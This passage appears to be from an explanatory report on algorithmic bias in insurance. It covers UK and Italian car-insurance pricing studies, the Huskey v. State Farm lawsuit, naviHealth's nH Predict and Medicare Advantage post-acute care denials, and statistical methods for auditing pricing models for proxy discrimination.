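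By June 2006, 48 states had passed laws or rules on insurers' use of credit information. Most drew on a model act that stops insurers from raising rates or refusing cover solely because of a customer's credit. This restriction is weak because insurers normally consider credit along with many other factors. A few states went further. Hawaii banned the use of credit in car insurance by statute, and California and Massachusetts did so in effect through their approval of rates. Maryland barred insurers from using credit for existing customers, and Oregon barred them from using it to cancel existing customers' policies or raise their rates.

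### The "ethnicity penalty" in UK car insurance

In 2022 Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice on debt and consumer problems, reported that people of color in Britain were paying more for car insurance. Among 18,000 people who reported their costs when seeking debt help from the charity in 2021, people of color paid an average of £250 a year more. In the charity's follow-up a year later, *Discriminatory Pricing*, Hann, Lynn and colleagues say a regression analysis confirmed the pattern. The charity says the gap held regardless of gender, age and income. A later version of the analysis, with 20,495 people, found a gap of £307.

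Each person reported their own ethnicity and costs, which is a strength of these figures. But people seeking debt advice are not typical drivers, and the charity had no data on their claims. It also couldn't account for where they lived, which strongly affects the price of car insurance.

The charity therefore also commissioned 649 mystery shops, in which researchers requested quotes for six invented customers at eight postcodes, keeping most details the same. In postcodes where more than half the residents were people of color, quotes were at least £280 a year higher. One of these areas had low crime, but its average quote was more than double the average in a mostly white area with much more crime.

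*Ethnicity penalty adds £280 to car insurance costs* reports that the mystery shopping also tested whether customers' names affected their quotes, and found no statistically significant difference. A white customer in one of the expensive postcodes would pay the higher price too. The charity was concerned because it estimated that 26% of people of color live in these postcodes, compared with 2% of white people.

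Citizens Advice said that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the difference. But with only eight postcodes, it is hard to separate the effect of ethnicity from other differences between neighborhoods. The charity called the research exploratory, a word the Association of British Insurers emphasized in its reply, according to Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance ethnicity penalty*. The association's policy director, James Dalton, told Insurance Times that "insurers never use ethnicity as a factor when setting prices". That may well be true, but it doesn't address the charity's concern that other data could act as a proxy for ethnicity.

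### What the regulator found

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK insurers, had the cost data that the charity lacked. Its findings came out in December 2025 (Croucher, 2025, *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates*). *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales* (Barakov, Barrett and colleagues) analyzed 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024, supplied by insurers with 57% of the market. The policies did not record ethnicity, so the researchers used the census to find the share of minority residents in each customer's neighborhood, an area of 1,000 to 3,000 people.

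Premiums rose with that share, and so did insurers' expected claims. The researchers then compared premiums after adjusting for each policy's expected claims cost, the customer's age group, the type of policy, whether the area was urban or rural, the customer's time with the insurer and whether the policy renewed automatically. The last column of the table shows the remaining difference in premiums compared with a hypothetical area where everyone was white.

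| Place | Minority residents | Average premium | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

The adjustments removed about nine-tenths of Luton's gap, which had been almost £300, but the remainder was statistically significant. In *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, Graeme Reynolds, an FCA director, suggests innocent explanations, including motoring convictions missing from the cost estimates and the way insurers share out fixed costs. He says the regulator doesn't know the reason and probably can't.

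This is much stronger evidence than eight postcodes, and it makes a £280 penalty for equal risk look very unlikely. But it doesn't rule out proxy discrimination, because it adjusts for risk using the insurers' own estimates. In the earlier example of the city and the countryside, the insurer charged exactly what it expected customers in each place to cost, so the FCA's method would find no unexplained gap, even though the whole price difference came from using location as a proxy.

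Barakov and colleagues checked the estimates against actual claims. Expected claims exceeded actual ones by a roughly constant amount in most areas, whatever the share of minority residents, though the difference was slightly larger in the tenth of areas with the highest share. This suggests that insurers were not inventing extra risk in minority neighborhoods. However, 53% of the records of actual claims were zero or unusable, so the researchers couldn't repeat the main analysis with them. The insurer in the city example would also pass this check, because its average cost for each place was correct.

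The method also adjusts for loyalty and automatic renewal. If minority customers were more likely to stay with an insurer that charged loyal customers extra, the method would count the added cost as explained by loyalty. It is therefore better at finding unequal prices among customers who are alike on these measures than at finding every way a pricing system could burden a group.

The study also combined all minority groups because some had too few people in each neighborhood to analyze separately. Areas with many minority residents were underrepresented in the data. The FCA publishes such research notes with a warning that they may not represent its official position.

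In a July 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted by Beyond the Vote (2026), Anne Pardoe of Citizens Advice acknowledged the finding that risk largely explained the price differences, but she was disappointed that "no action followed" to help people facing higher costs. Reynolds answers that premiums in these areas will fall only if claims costs do.

### Changing one detail at a time

*Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (Fabris et al., 2021) isolated the effect of personal traits more cleanly than either British study could. The researchers collected quotes, mostly through a popular price comparison website, for drivers who were identical except for chosen details. Birthplace and gender directly affected the prices, despite rules against using them. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos was quoted €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. The researchers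 confirmed both effects with quotes from one company's own website.

An audit like this doesn't need claims data to show that an insurer uses a trait, because the auditor changes only that trait. But it can't show whether drivers born abroad make more claims. The method works best for traits that the form asks about. If a British insurer never asks for a customer's ethnicity, an auditor can change only clues to it, such as the name and postcode, and changing the postcode also changes the local traffic and risk of theft.

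### Huskey v. State Farm

Unlike the earlier cases, which concern prices, a federal lawsuit against State Farm concerns how the company handles claims. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners in Illinois, allege that State Farm uses algorithms to separate simple claims from complex or possibly fraudulent ones, and that the algorithms send too many Black customers' claims for extra scrutiny. They sued under the Fair Housing Act, which allows disparate impact suits, so they don't have to prove that State Farm meant to discriminate.

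The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) relies on a 2021 survey in which the polling company YouGov questioned 648 white and 151 Black homeowners in the Midwest who had State Farm policies.

| What customers reported | White | Black | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
| Requests for extra paperwork | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
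| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

The paperwork gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in contacts is weaker evidence because it misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. All three findings rely on customers' memories, and the percentages compare all customers of each race without matching claims by size or type of damage. If Black customers in the survey had more complicated claims, perhaps because their houses were older, some of the difference could exist without any bias in the screening.

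A storm in March 2022 tore the roof covering off Wynn's townhouse and the three attached to it. According to the complaint, her white neighbor, who also had a State Farm policy, suffered similar damage and filed a claim on the same day. Wynn's claim took about three months longer, required more documents and inspections, and covered her repairs less fully. She estimates she dealt with State Farm employees at least 50 times. The comparison controls for the storm and the type of building, but it involves only two customers and doesn't show that an algorithm was responsible.

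The complaint's evidence about the algorithms is mostly indirect. It describes State Farm's data systems and relationships with software vendors, and infers that these tools or similar ones screen claims. It also describes how bias could reinforce itself. If a tool sends more Black customers' claims to investigators, they will find more fraud among those customers, and the tool may then learn to send even more of their claims. This mechanism is plausible, but the complaint doesn't demonstrate it at State Farm.

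State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Fair Housing Act did not cover these claims and that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged a disparate impact. It also relied on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, under which a state's insurance rules can take precedence over some federal statutes, and disputed Huskey's right to seek an injunction. In September 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) dismissed two of the three housing claims and Huskey's request for an injunction. It allowed the remaining claim, about discrimination in services connected with housing, to proceed. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that State Farm discriminated.

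In February 2024 a magistrate judge limited the first round of evidence-gathering to any tools State Farm used to sort claims. The judge wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and denied the plaintiffs' request to make it hand over more material. Evidence-gathering was still under way in February 2026, more than three years after the lawsuit began, and the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse provides the docket under *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*.

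### How far does each finding go?

A raw gap shows that one group pays more or gets worse service. A gap that remains after controls for risk is stronger evidence of unfair treatment, but unmeasured differences in risk could still explain it. To demonstrate proxy use, a researcher must show that a permitted variable gets some of its predictive power from its link to a protected characteristic.

| Case | Furthest category reached | What is missing |
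|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission, credit scores | Proxy use, with a small effect | How individual insurers used the scores in their prices |
| Consumer Reports, New York quotes | Raw gap by credit, not race | Claims costs and customers' race |
| Citizens Advice | Raw gap | Claims costs |
| FCA | Small gap after risk controls | A measure of risk independent of insurers' models |
| Italian audit | Direct use of gender and birthplace | Claims costs |
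| Huskey v. State Farm | Raw gap, as alleged | Comparable claims, and proof of what the algorithms do |

The Italian audit doesn't fit neatly into the three categories. Quoting different prices to otherwise identical men and women is direct discrimination, so no one needs to look for a proxy. Birthplace is harder to classify, because an insurer could use it as a stand-in for ethnicity or for something else, such as experience of driving on Italian roads.

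Only the federal credit study measured a proxy effect. It had both people's claims and their race and ethnicity from government records. The FCA had far more policies and more recent data, but it could not run the same test because it lacked individual ethnicity and an independent measure of risk. In *Huskey*, the court has postponed the exchange of State Farm's claims data until a second phase. Those records would let the plaintiffs compare claims of similar size and type, which was not possible with the survey data.

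## Do claims algorithms predict care needs or limit payment?

The plaintiffs suing State Farm still don't know how it sorts claims. Much more is known about nH Predict, which estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving the hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. Internal documents show that naviHealth graded staff on how closely patients' stays matched the estimates. The number of people who lost care as a result is much less clear, partly because the most widely quoted statistics measure a different decision.

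For this kind of care, known as post-acute care, insurers first decide whether to approve a patient's admission to a facility, usually through prior authorization, and later decide when to stop paying. The facility may be a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy; an inpatient rehabilitation facility, which provides more intensive therapy; or a long-term acute care hospital, which treats critically ill patients for weeks.

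### How nH Predict estimates a stay

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, described how case managers use the software in a series of investigations. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and estimates how much therapy the patient will need, how long the stay will last and when the patient should leave. Staff run it once in the hospital and again when the patient arrives at a nursing facility. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

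The estimate is based on how long earlier patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the care-management algorithm, told the reporters that length of stay is "not some biological variable". Some patients leave early because they can't afford to stay, and others because family can help them at home. A model can accurately predict when patients will leave and still underestimate the care that someone living alone will need. NaviHealth said the database includes information on patients' locations and "social vulnerability", but it did not disclose the exact sources. It had published no studies of how well the tool performs in practice.

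The estimates could also shrink over time. If patients with a certain injury need 20 days but leave after 17 because the insurer stops paying, their records will show 17-day stays. If the database includes those records, it will produce shorter estimates for later patients. Nobody outside naviHealth can check whether this has happened, but the company said the database covers other Medicare Advantage members, whose stays insurers already manage.

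An accurate average can still be a poor limit on payment. Suppose half of all patients with a certain set of problems need 12 days of nursing home care and the other half need 22. The average is 17, and a nursing home could reasonably use it to decide when to order equipment for a patient's home. But if the insurer uses the same average to stop paying on day 17, the first group gets all the care it needs and the second gets five days less than it needs.

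Several former naviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that they found the tool helpful for understanding patients and objected only to how the company applied it. The company was also responding to a real problem, since nursing homes had for decades made money by keeping patients as long as possible, sometimes billing Medicare for care that patients didn't need.

### The 1% target

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, a case manager's goals for 2023 included keeping the variance from the estimated length of stay to "<1% overall". The goal for 2022 had been less than 3%. The company calculated the variance across patients, so under the 2023 goal, if the software allotted 10 patients a combined 100 days, they could stay no more than 101 days in total.

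This target is looser than a limit on every stay, because one patient can stay longer if another leaves early. But a case manager who followed patients' needs would often miss it by chance. Suppose they have 27 patients with estimates of 17 days each, and the time each patient needs typically varies by about 8 days in either direction (one standard deviation). The estimates total 459 days, so a 1% margin allows fewer than five extra days, but the total would typically vary by about 42 days. Even if the estimates were right on average, the case manager would miss the target about 46% of the time. The safest way to meet it would be to push for shorter stays.

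The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which patients soon went back to the hospital or chose to recover at home. A patient who became seriously ill and returned to the hospital after three days would therefore have helped the case manager meet the target, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The 2022 document did not mention short stays, so the drop from 3% to 1% may overstate how much the goal tightened.

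NaviHealth told the reporters that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. It said it would not apply the target to individual patients' care. UnitedHealth said naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's coverage criteria. NaviHealth has described the tool as a guide that helps families and health care providers plan.

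These replies don't rule out that the algorithm strongly influenced coverage. A physician made the final decision, but a case manager assembled the records and decided whether to request more days or recommend a denial. If case managers stopped requesting extensions, physicians had fewer to approve. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said that most of her requests for longer stays were refused and that the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines.

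A training document told case managers how to respond if a nurse argued that a patient could not leave safely. They were to explain that the projection came from a comparison with similar patients, adjusted for severity. The document includes the question, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the aim was to get nursing homes to provide evidence. Still, the wording implies that the estimate is correct until someone proves otherwise.

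In at least one case, an algorithm's estimate of a patient's stay was part of the argument for ending payment. Frances Walter, 85, entered a Wisconsin nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder, and naviHealth's algorithm predicted that she would stay 16.6 days. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that number when asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, when she still couldn't dress herself or use the bathroom alone. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

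Walter's case involved a different insurer and came before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020, so the later targets can't have caused it. A single case that went to a judge also doesn't show how often such denials happen.

### What Senate investigators found at UnitedHealthcare

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. Together the three companies cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members.

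In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare was testing a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to people for review. According to minutes of an internal committee meeting, testing had produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate". The explanation in the minutes was that reviewers had originally missed evidence against approval. The committee tentatively approved the model the next month.

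According to the Senate subcommittee, clinicians still made the denials, but they denied more requests when they used the technology. The model may have helped them catch requests that didn't meet Medicare's rules, or it may have drawn their attention to reasons for refusing and away from reasons for approving. The subcommittee did not have the extra denials independently reviewed, so the minutes don't show which explanation is right.

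In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal and win. According to an email, the goal was "making the correct decision early in the process". The subcommittee suspected that the company wanted to fix only the denials that patients would contest.

The choice of label matters here too, because a model trained on past appeals predicts who will object, which is a poor proxy for who was wrongly denied. A very sick patient with no relatives to handle the paperwork might get a low score even with a strong case for care. But the emails describe the model as an idea under discussion, and the report doesn't say that UnitedHealthcare built it.

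The report's most quoted finding is that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. Its denial rate for all types of care hardly changed, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022.

### Did the algorithm cause the increase?

The Senate subcommittee published denial rates for each type of facility. The last row of each group below is the average of these rates, weighted by the number of requests.

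| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UnitedHealthcare** | | | |
| Skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 83.7% |
| All three | 8.7% | 10.9% | 22.7% |
| **Humana** | | | |
| Skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 51.3% |
| Long-term acute care | 57.3% | 39.9% | 61.4% |
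| All three | 20.7% | 20.2% | 24.6% |
| **CVS** | | | |
| Skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 48.1% |
| Long-term acute care | 61.7% | 66.0% | 72.5% |
| All three | 24.1% | 24.6% | 25.9% |

These rates measure refusals to admit patients, while the 1% target concerned how long patients stayed after admission. UnitedHealthcare could have cut thousands of stays short without changing any number in the table. It told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make admission decisions, but notes in a company presentation from January 2022 describe a coordinator completing nH Predict in the hospital "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare said the document was wrong if it implied that the tool made those decisions.

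Skilled nursing accounts for only part of the increase in UnitedHealthcare's denials. The company issued about 48,000 more denials in 2022 than in 2020, and roughly 46% of those additional denials were for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals. An estimate of how long someone will stay in a nursing facility can't directly explain those denials, although a tool that recommended where patients should go might.

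Changes in denial rates only partly match the timing of naviHealth's involvement. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing had nearly tripled by 2020, before it moved this work to naviHealth in 2021. The rate then tripled again by 2022, naviHealth's first full year in charge. At Humana, which had used naviHealth for some post-acute care since 2017, the skilled nursing rate was lower in 2022 than in 2019. CVS denied a larger share of skilled nursing requests than UnitedHealthcare in every year. Across all three types of facility, UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate started well below those of its two rivals and ended slightly below them.

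UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for inpatient rehabilitation rose by 30 percentage points in two years, far more than at the other two companies, and the subcommittee found no sign that patients had become less sick. NaviHealth may also have increased denials through its staff, training and performance goals, regardless of what its software predicted. Isolating the effect of nH Predict would require comparing decisions made with and without its estimate for similar patients.

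### What CVS and Humana were optimizing

CVS's documents are in some ways more revealing because they include the cost of errors. In 2019 the company was developing a model to approve admissions automatically. It trained the model on past requests and tested it at two settings on nearly half a million requests from Medicare Advantage members, according to the Senate subcommittee.

A "mistake" meant automatically approving a request that CVS staff thought the company should have denied. At the setting meant to maximize savings, the model made mistakes on 1.5% of requests and saved a net $3.6 million. At the setting meant to maximize automatic approvals, the mistake rate was 2.1%, and CVS would have lost more than $400,000. The company then focused on the savings setting.

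CVS's calculation compared the labor saved by automation with the cost of care the company would otherwise have refused. CVS's past decisions were assumed to be correct, so the calculation could not count patients whom staff had wrongly denied. The mistake rate was 5.2% for post-acute care, compared with 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions, and a later presentation suggested automatically approving only 2% of post-acute requests. The model could only approve requests, but the calculation still determined how many had to wait for human review. In May 2023, CVS began using a version of the model for skilled nursing facilities only.

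CVS had much more to gain from denials than from automation. In 2022 it estimated that automatically approving hospital and other inpatient admissions could save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs across all its insurance business. Denying such admissions had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs. According to an agenda from that year, the company had put aside a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Between 2019 and 2022, the number of post-acute requests it reviewed rose by 57.5%, while enrollment grew by about 40%.

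In April 2021, a CVS executive told colleagues she had been asked to find $19.5 million in Medicare savings for the following year. One proposal was to use Post-Acute Analytics, a vendor's AI system that monitored patients in skilled nursing facilities. By November, CVS expected the system to save $77.3 million over three years. The company ended the program in 2023. CVS said its technologies could not issue final denials. It also said reviewers could see the tools' recommendations, but it did not direct reviewers to read or rely on them.

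The Senate subcommittee found no evidence of how much algorithms contributed to denials at Humana. It focused on training sessions held in late 2021 for more than 100 reviewers. One presentation described long-term acute care hospitals as a "high cost intervention", and both sample cases ended in a denial. Humana's denial rate for these hospitals was 54% higher in 2022 than in 2020, but only 7% higher than in 2019. The 2020 comparison exaggerates the increase because Humana had suspended some reviews during the pandemic. Whatever effect the training had on denials, it shows that a company can shift its reviewers' attention toward cost without a predictive model.

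### How many denials are wrong?

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the best-known lawsuit over nH Predict, the plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the reversal rate is not necessarily the tool's overall error rate, although many people have read it that way.

If 0.2% of denials are appealed and 90% of those appeals succeed, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody has reviewed the other 9,980 denials, so the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998. The reversal rate can't narrow this range, because people who appeal may have unusually strong cases, or a relative or nursing home willing to fight for them.

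Better data on appeals have since appeared. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 7.7% of requests in full or in part. Patients or their providers appealed 11.5% of those denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives federal inspectors' figures for each type of facility. The table applies each set of rates to 10,000 denials.

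| Denials | Appealed | Appeals won | Fewest wrong | Most wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As alleged in *Lokken* | 0.2% | 90% | 18 | 9,998 |
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 928 | 9,778 |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 1,710 | 9,910 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 1,333 | 8,233 |
| Long-term acute care, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 1,296 | 7,696 |

The ranges are still very wide, but their lower ends are more informative than in *Lokken*. Insurers reversed at least one in six of all their skilled nursing denials, even though most patients never appealed.

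Even those minimums hold only if every successful appeal corrected a mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents that the patient supplied later, so the original denial could have been reasonable. Insurers may also reverse denials to protect their plans' star ratings, the quality scores that people see when they choose a plan. If an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's rating. A Humana training presentation in the Senate documents makes the same connection. A 95% reversal rate might therefore partly reflect insurers' reluctance to defend borderline denials.

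A high reversal rate need not discourage an insurer from denying care, since denials can be profitable even if the insurer loses nearly every appeal. Out of 100 denials for skilled nursing, patients appeal about 18 and win 17, so 83 stand. The Senate subcommittee puts the average cost in traditional Medicare at $14,650 for a skilled nursing stay and $1,907 for 30 days of care at home. If all 83 patients went home instead, the insurer would save about $1 million at those prices. Actual savings would differ, since insurers negotiate their own rates and some patients would need other care.

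Reviewing a sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed, is a much better way to find the error rate. Inspectors at the Department of Health and Human Services did this for requests denied in 2019. According to the Senate subcommittee, they found that 13% should have been approved under Medicare's rules, which would be about 85,000 wrong denials that year.

According to KFF, patients appealed 7.5% of denials that year and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6% of denials. Comparing that 6% with the 13% suggests that roughly half of wrong denials were never corrected, although the data don't cover exactly the same requests. Although the 13% covers many kinds of care and isn't specific to nH Predict, it is far below 90%.

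### What federal inspectors found in 2026

The department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) published two more reports on the subject in June 2026, covering requests that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* deals with skilled nursing facilities, where the insurers together denied 12% of requests, with individual rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%.

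NaviHealth processed half of these requests, working for its parent company and other insurers. It denied 14% of the requests it handled, while insurers that did the work themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had at first been refused care they needed, and questioned whether insurers were training and supervising contractors properly.

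The 14% and 11% rates are raw, so differences between patients could explain some of the gap. For example, insurers and contractors denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests for everyone else. A contractor that handled more nursing home residents would tend to have a higher denial rate. But patient mix is less likely to explain why almost all appealed denials were overturned.

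HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that the biggest companies denied requests for long-term acute care and inpatient rehabilitation more often than most of their peers. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, higher rates than those of insurers' own staff or other contractors. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed post-acute care by an average of five to six days across all the companies.

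The inspectors also found that for-profit plans were more likely than nonprofit plans to deny skilled nursing. In a passage quoted by the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, they said this suggested financial incentives might be part of the reason. All of these findings are about companies and contractors, and they don't identify which requests involved an algorithm. They also count admissions, so they provide little evidence about whether nH Predict ended stays too early.

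In July 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to UnitedHealthcare's chief executive that the disparities found in 2024 had persisted or worsened. The evidence that they worsened is thin. According to the letter (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026), the company's denial rate for skilled nursing rose from 12.6% in 2022 to 12.9% in June 2024, but such a small difference between a full year and a single month could easily be noise. For inpatient rehabilitation, the letter's figure of 66% is lower than the 71.4% in the subcommittee's earlier report. It is fair to say the disparities persisted, particularly since UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the skilled nursing denials that patients appealed.

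The senators asked whether UnitedHealthcare still required a human to make final denials, and what it did to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing staff. They also asked how many notices it had sent ending coverage of nursing facility stays, how long patients had stayed before getting one, and how many got another after winning an appeal. Those records would be much more relevant to nH Predict than admission rates are. If notices clustered around the predicted discharge date, whatever the patient's condition, that would be strong evidence that the company used the estimate as a limit.

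### The lawsuits against UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna

Patients and families filed *Estate of Lokken* in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their amended complaint, quoted in the Columbia Law Review article *AI-Generated Denials*, alleges that UnitedHealth used AI "in place of real medical professionals". UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions.

In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith continue. The plan's documents told members that physicians and other clinical staff would make coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should cover. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that nH Predict replaced the judgment the company had promised,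 but not that it raised denial rates across the country. In March 2026 the court was still ruling on what internal evidence UnitedHealth had to produce, and it had not decided whether the allegations were true.

A separate lawsuit accuses Humana of using nH Predict to deny care to its members. Slashdot's *AI Cannot Be Used To Deny Health Care Coverage* (2024), which reposts an Ars Technica article, reports that both suits seek class-action status. It also reports that federal officials told insurers in a memo that they can't rely on an algorithm alone to deny coverage. Some states have since added this limit to their own laws.

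Humana's internal policy says that clinicians keep the authority to make decisions. The Senate subcommittee noted that the company used the term "augmented intelligence" for its own tools but "Artificial Intelligence" for those of outside contractors, and inferred that naviHealth may have had more freedom to leave people out of decisions. The difference in wording is weak evidence for that inference. Humana's low denial rate for skilled nursing is also a weak defense, because the lawsuit is about payment that stopped after patients were admitted.

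The case against Cigna involves a simpler tool called PxDx, which checks whether the procedure on a claim matches a diagnosis that Cigna accepts for it. The plaintiffs allege that when the codes didn't match, Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. If so, those denials were based on the code check alone. Cigna says PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment. But a patient whose claim fails the check may still have to pay the bill.

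## How do auditors test a pricing model for proxy discrimination?

An auditor can test a pricing model without internal documents, because insurers quote prices to people who ask. The auditor collects many quotes and uses regression to check whether a protected group pays more than its risk explains. Reporters and Senate investigators, by contrast, relied mainly on internal documents to learn how claims algorithms worked.

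The formula an auditor uses for statistical uncertainty can reverse the result of a test. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, tested 34 Illinois car insurers for proxy discrimination. They flagged none of the insurers when they used a common formula, but found a statistically significant effect at all 34 when they used a corrected one.

### Decisions before the first quote

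Huang and Hooker list eight decisions that the auditor should record before looking at any data. Someone who chooses the test after seeing the prices can pick one that gives the answer they want.

The auditor first chooses a fairness criterion. Conditional demographic parity suits an audit of the whole price, while a test for proxy discrimination suits an audit of one variable already suspected of standing in for race or sex.

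The auditor specifies the protected characteristic and, if nobody has recorded it, how to infer it. The auditor then chooses the accepted risk factors, ideally ones the regulator already recognizes, and the outcome to study, such as the quoted premium or the cost of claims. The auditor also sets the tolerance, chooses a method for calculating uncertainty, and decides how many insurers and variables to test, since testing more variables raises the chance of a false alarm. Finally, the auditor selects a sample of quotes, which should reflect the insurer's real customers.

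Auditors should send all the quote requests within a short period, in case the insurer updates its model partway through. *Fairness Testing for Insurance Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026), a companion paper for actuaries, advises auditors to log requests that return no price as well. If those failures are more common for one group, the auditor should report that as a possible disparity.

### The parity test

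The test of conditional demographic parity uses one regression:

P = μ₀ + β·A + γ·X + r.

P is the premium, and A is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else. X is the set of accepted risk factors, and r is the part of the premium the formula doesn't explain. Auditors focus on β, the average difference in premium between the groups among customers with the same accepted risk factors.

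Insurers usually build premiums by multiplying factors together, so auditors often replace P with its logarithm. The ratio of the protected group's premium to the other group's is then e^β. If β is 0.10, for example, the ratio is about 1.105, so the protected group pays about 10.5% more.

The regression assumes the gap is the same at every level of risk. If the protected group pays $50 too much in risky areas and $50 too little in safe ones, β can be near zero despite both errors.

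### The coefficient-shift test

To test whether a variable W acts as a proxy, the auditor fits two regressions, first without the protected characteristic and then with it:

P = μ + φ·W + γ·X + r

P = μ′ + φ′·W + κ·A + γ′·X + r′.

The test measures how much W's coefficient shifts when A is added to the formula (φ − φ′). A shift means that W had been absorbing part of A's effect. Huang and Hooker flag a variable if the shift is statistically significant and exceeds 10% of the original coefficient. They describe the 10% threshold as their own judgment.

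The Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in its study of credit scores, but with claims as the outcome, which is an important difference. In the earlier city and countryside example, the insurer charges $120 more in the city although location has no effect of its own.

| Outcome in the regression | City coefficient without group | City coefficient with group | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of claims | $120 | $0 | $120 |
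| Quoted price | $120 | $120 | $0 |

The test fully detects the proxy when the outcome is claims but finds nothing when the outcome is price, because the insurer calculates the price from location alone, leaving no variation for group membership to explain. An auditor who includes every rating factor in the correct form will always find no shift in a regression on prices if the insurer doesn't use race directly. A shift can appear there only if the auditor has left out some of the insurer's factors or simplified how they work. It can be a useful lead, but it is weaker evidence of proxy discrimination than a shift in a regression on claims.

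### Pass, fail or insufficient information

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that the price gap between groups is zero. An unfair insurer can pass when there are too few quotes to distinguish the gap from noise, and a fair insurer can fail over a difference of a dollar or two when there are very many.

Equivalence testing, which comes from drug regulation, starts from the opposite assumption. The auditor sets a tolerance δ in advance and presumes that the gap is at least that large:

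H₀: |gap| ≥ δ, against H₁: |gap| < δ.

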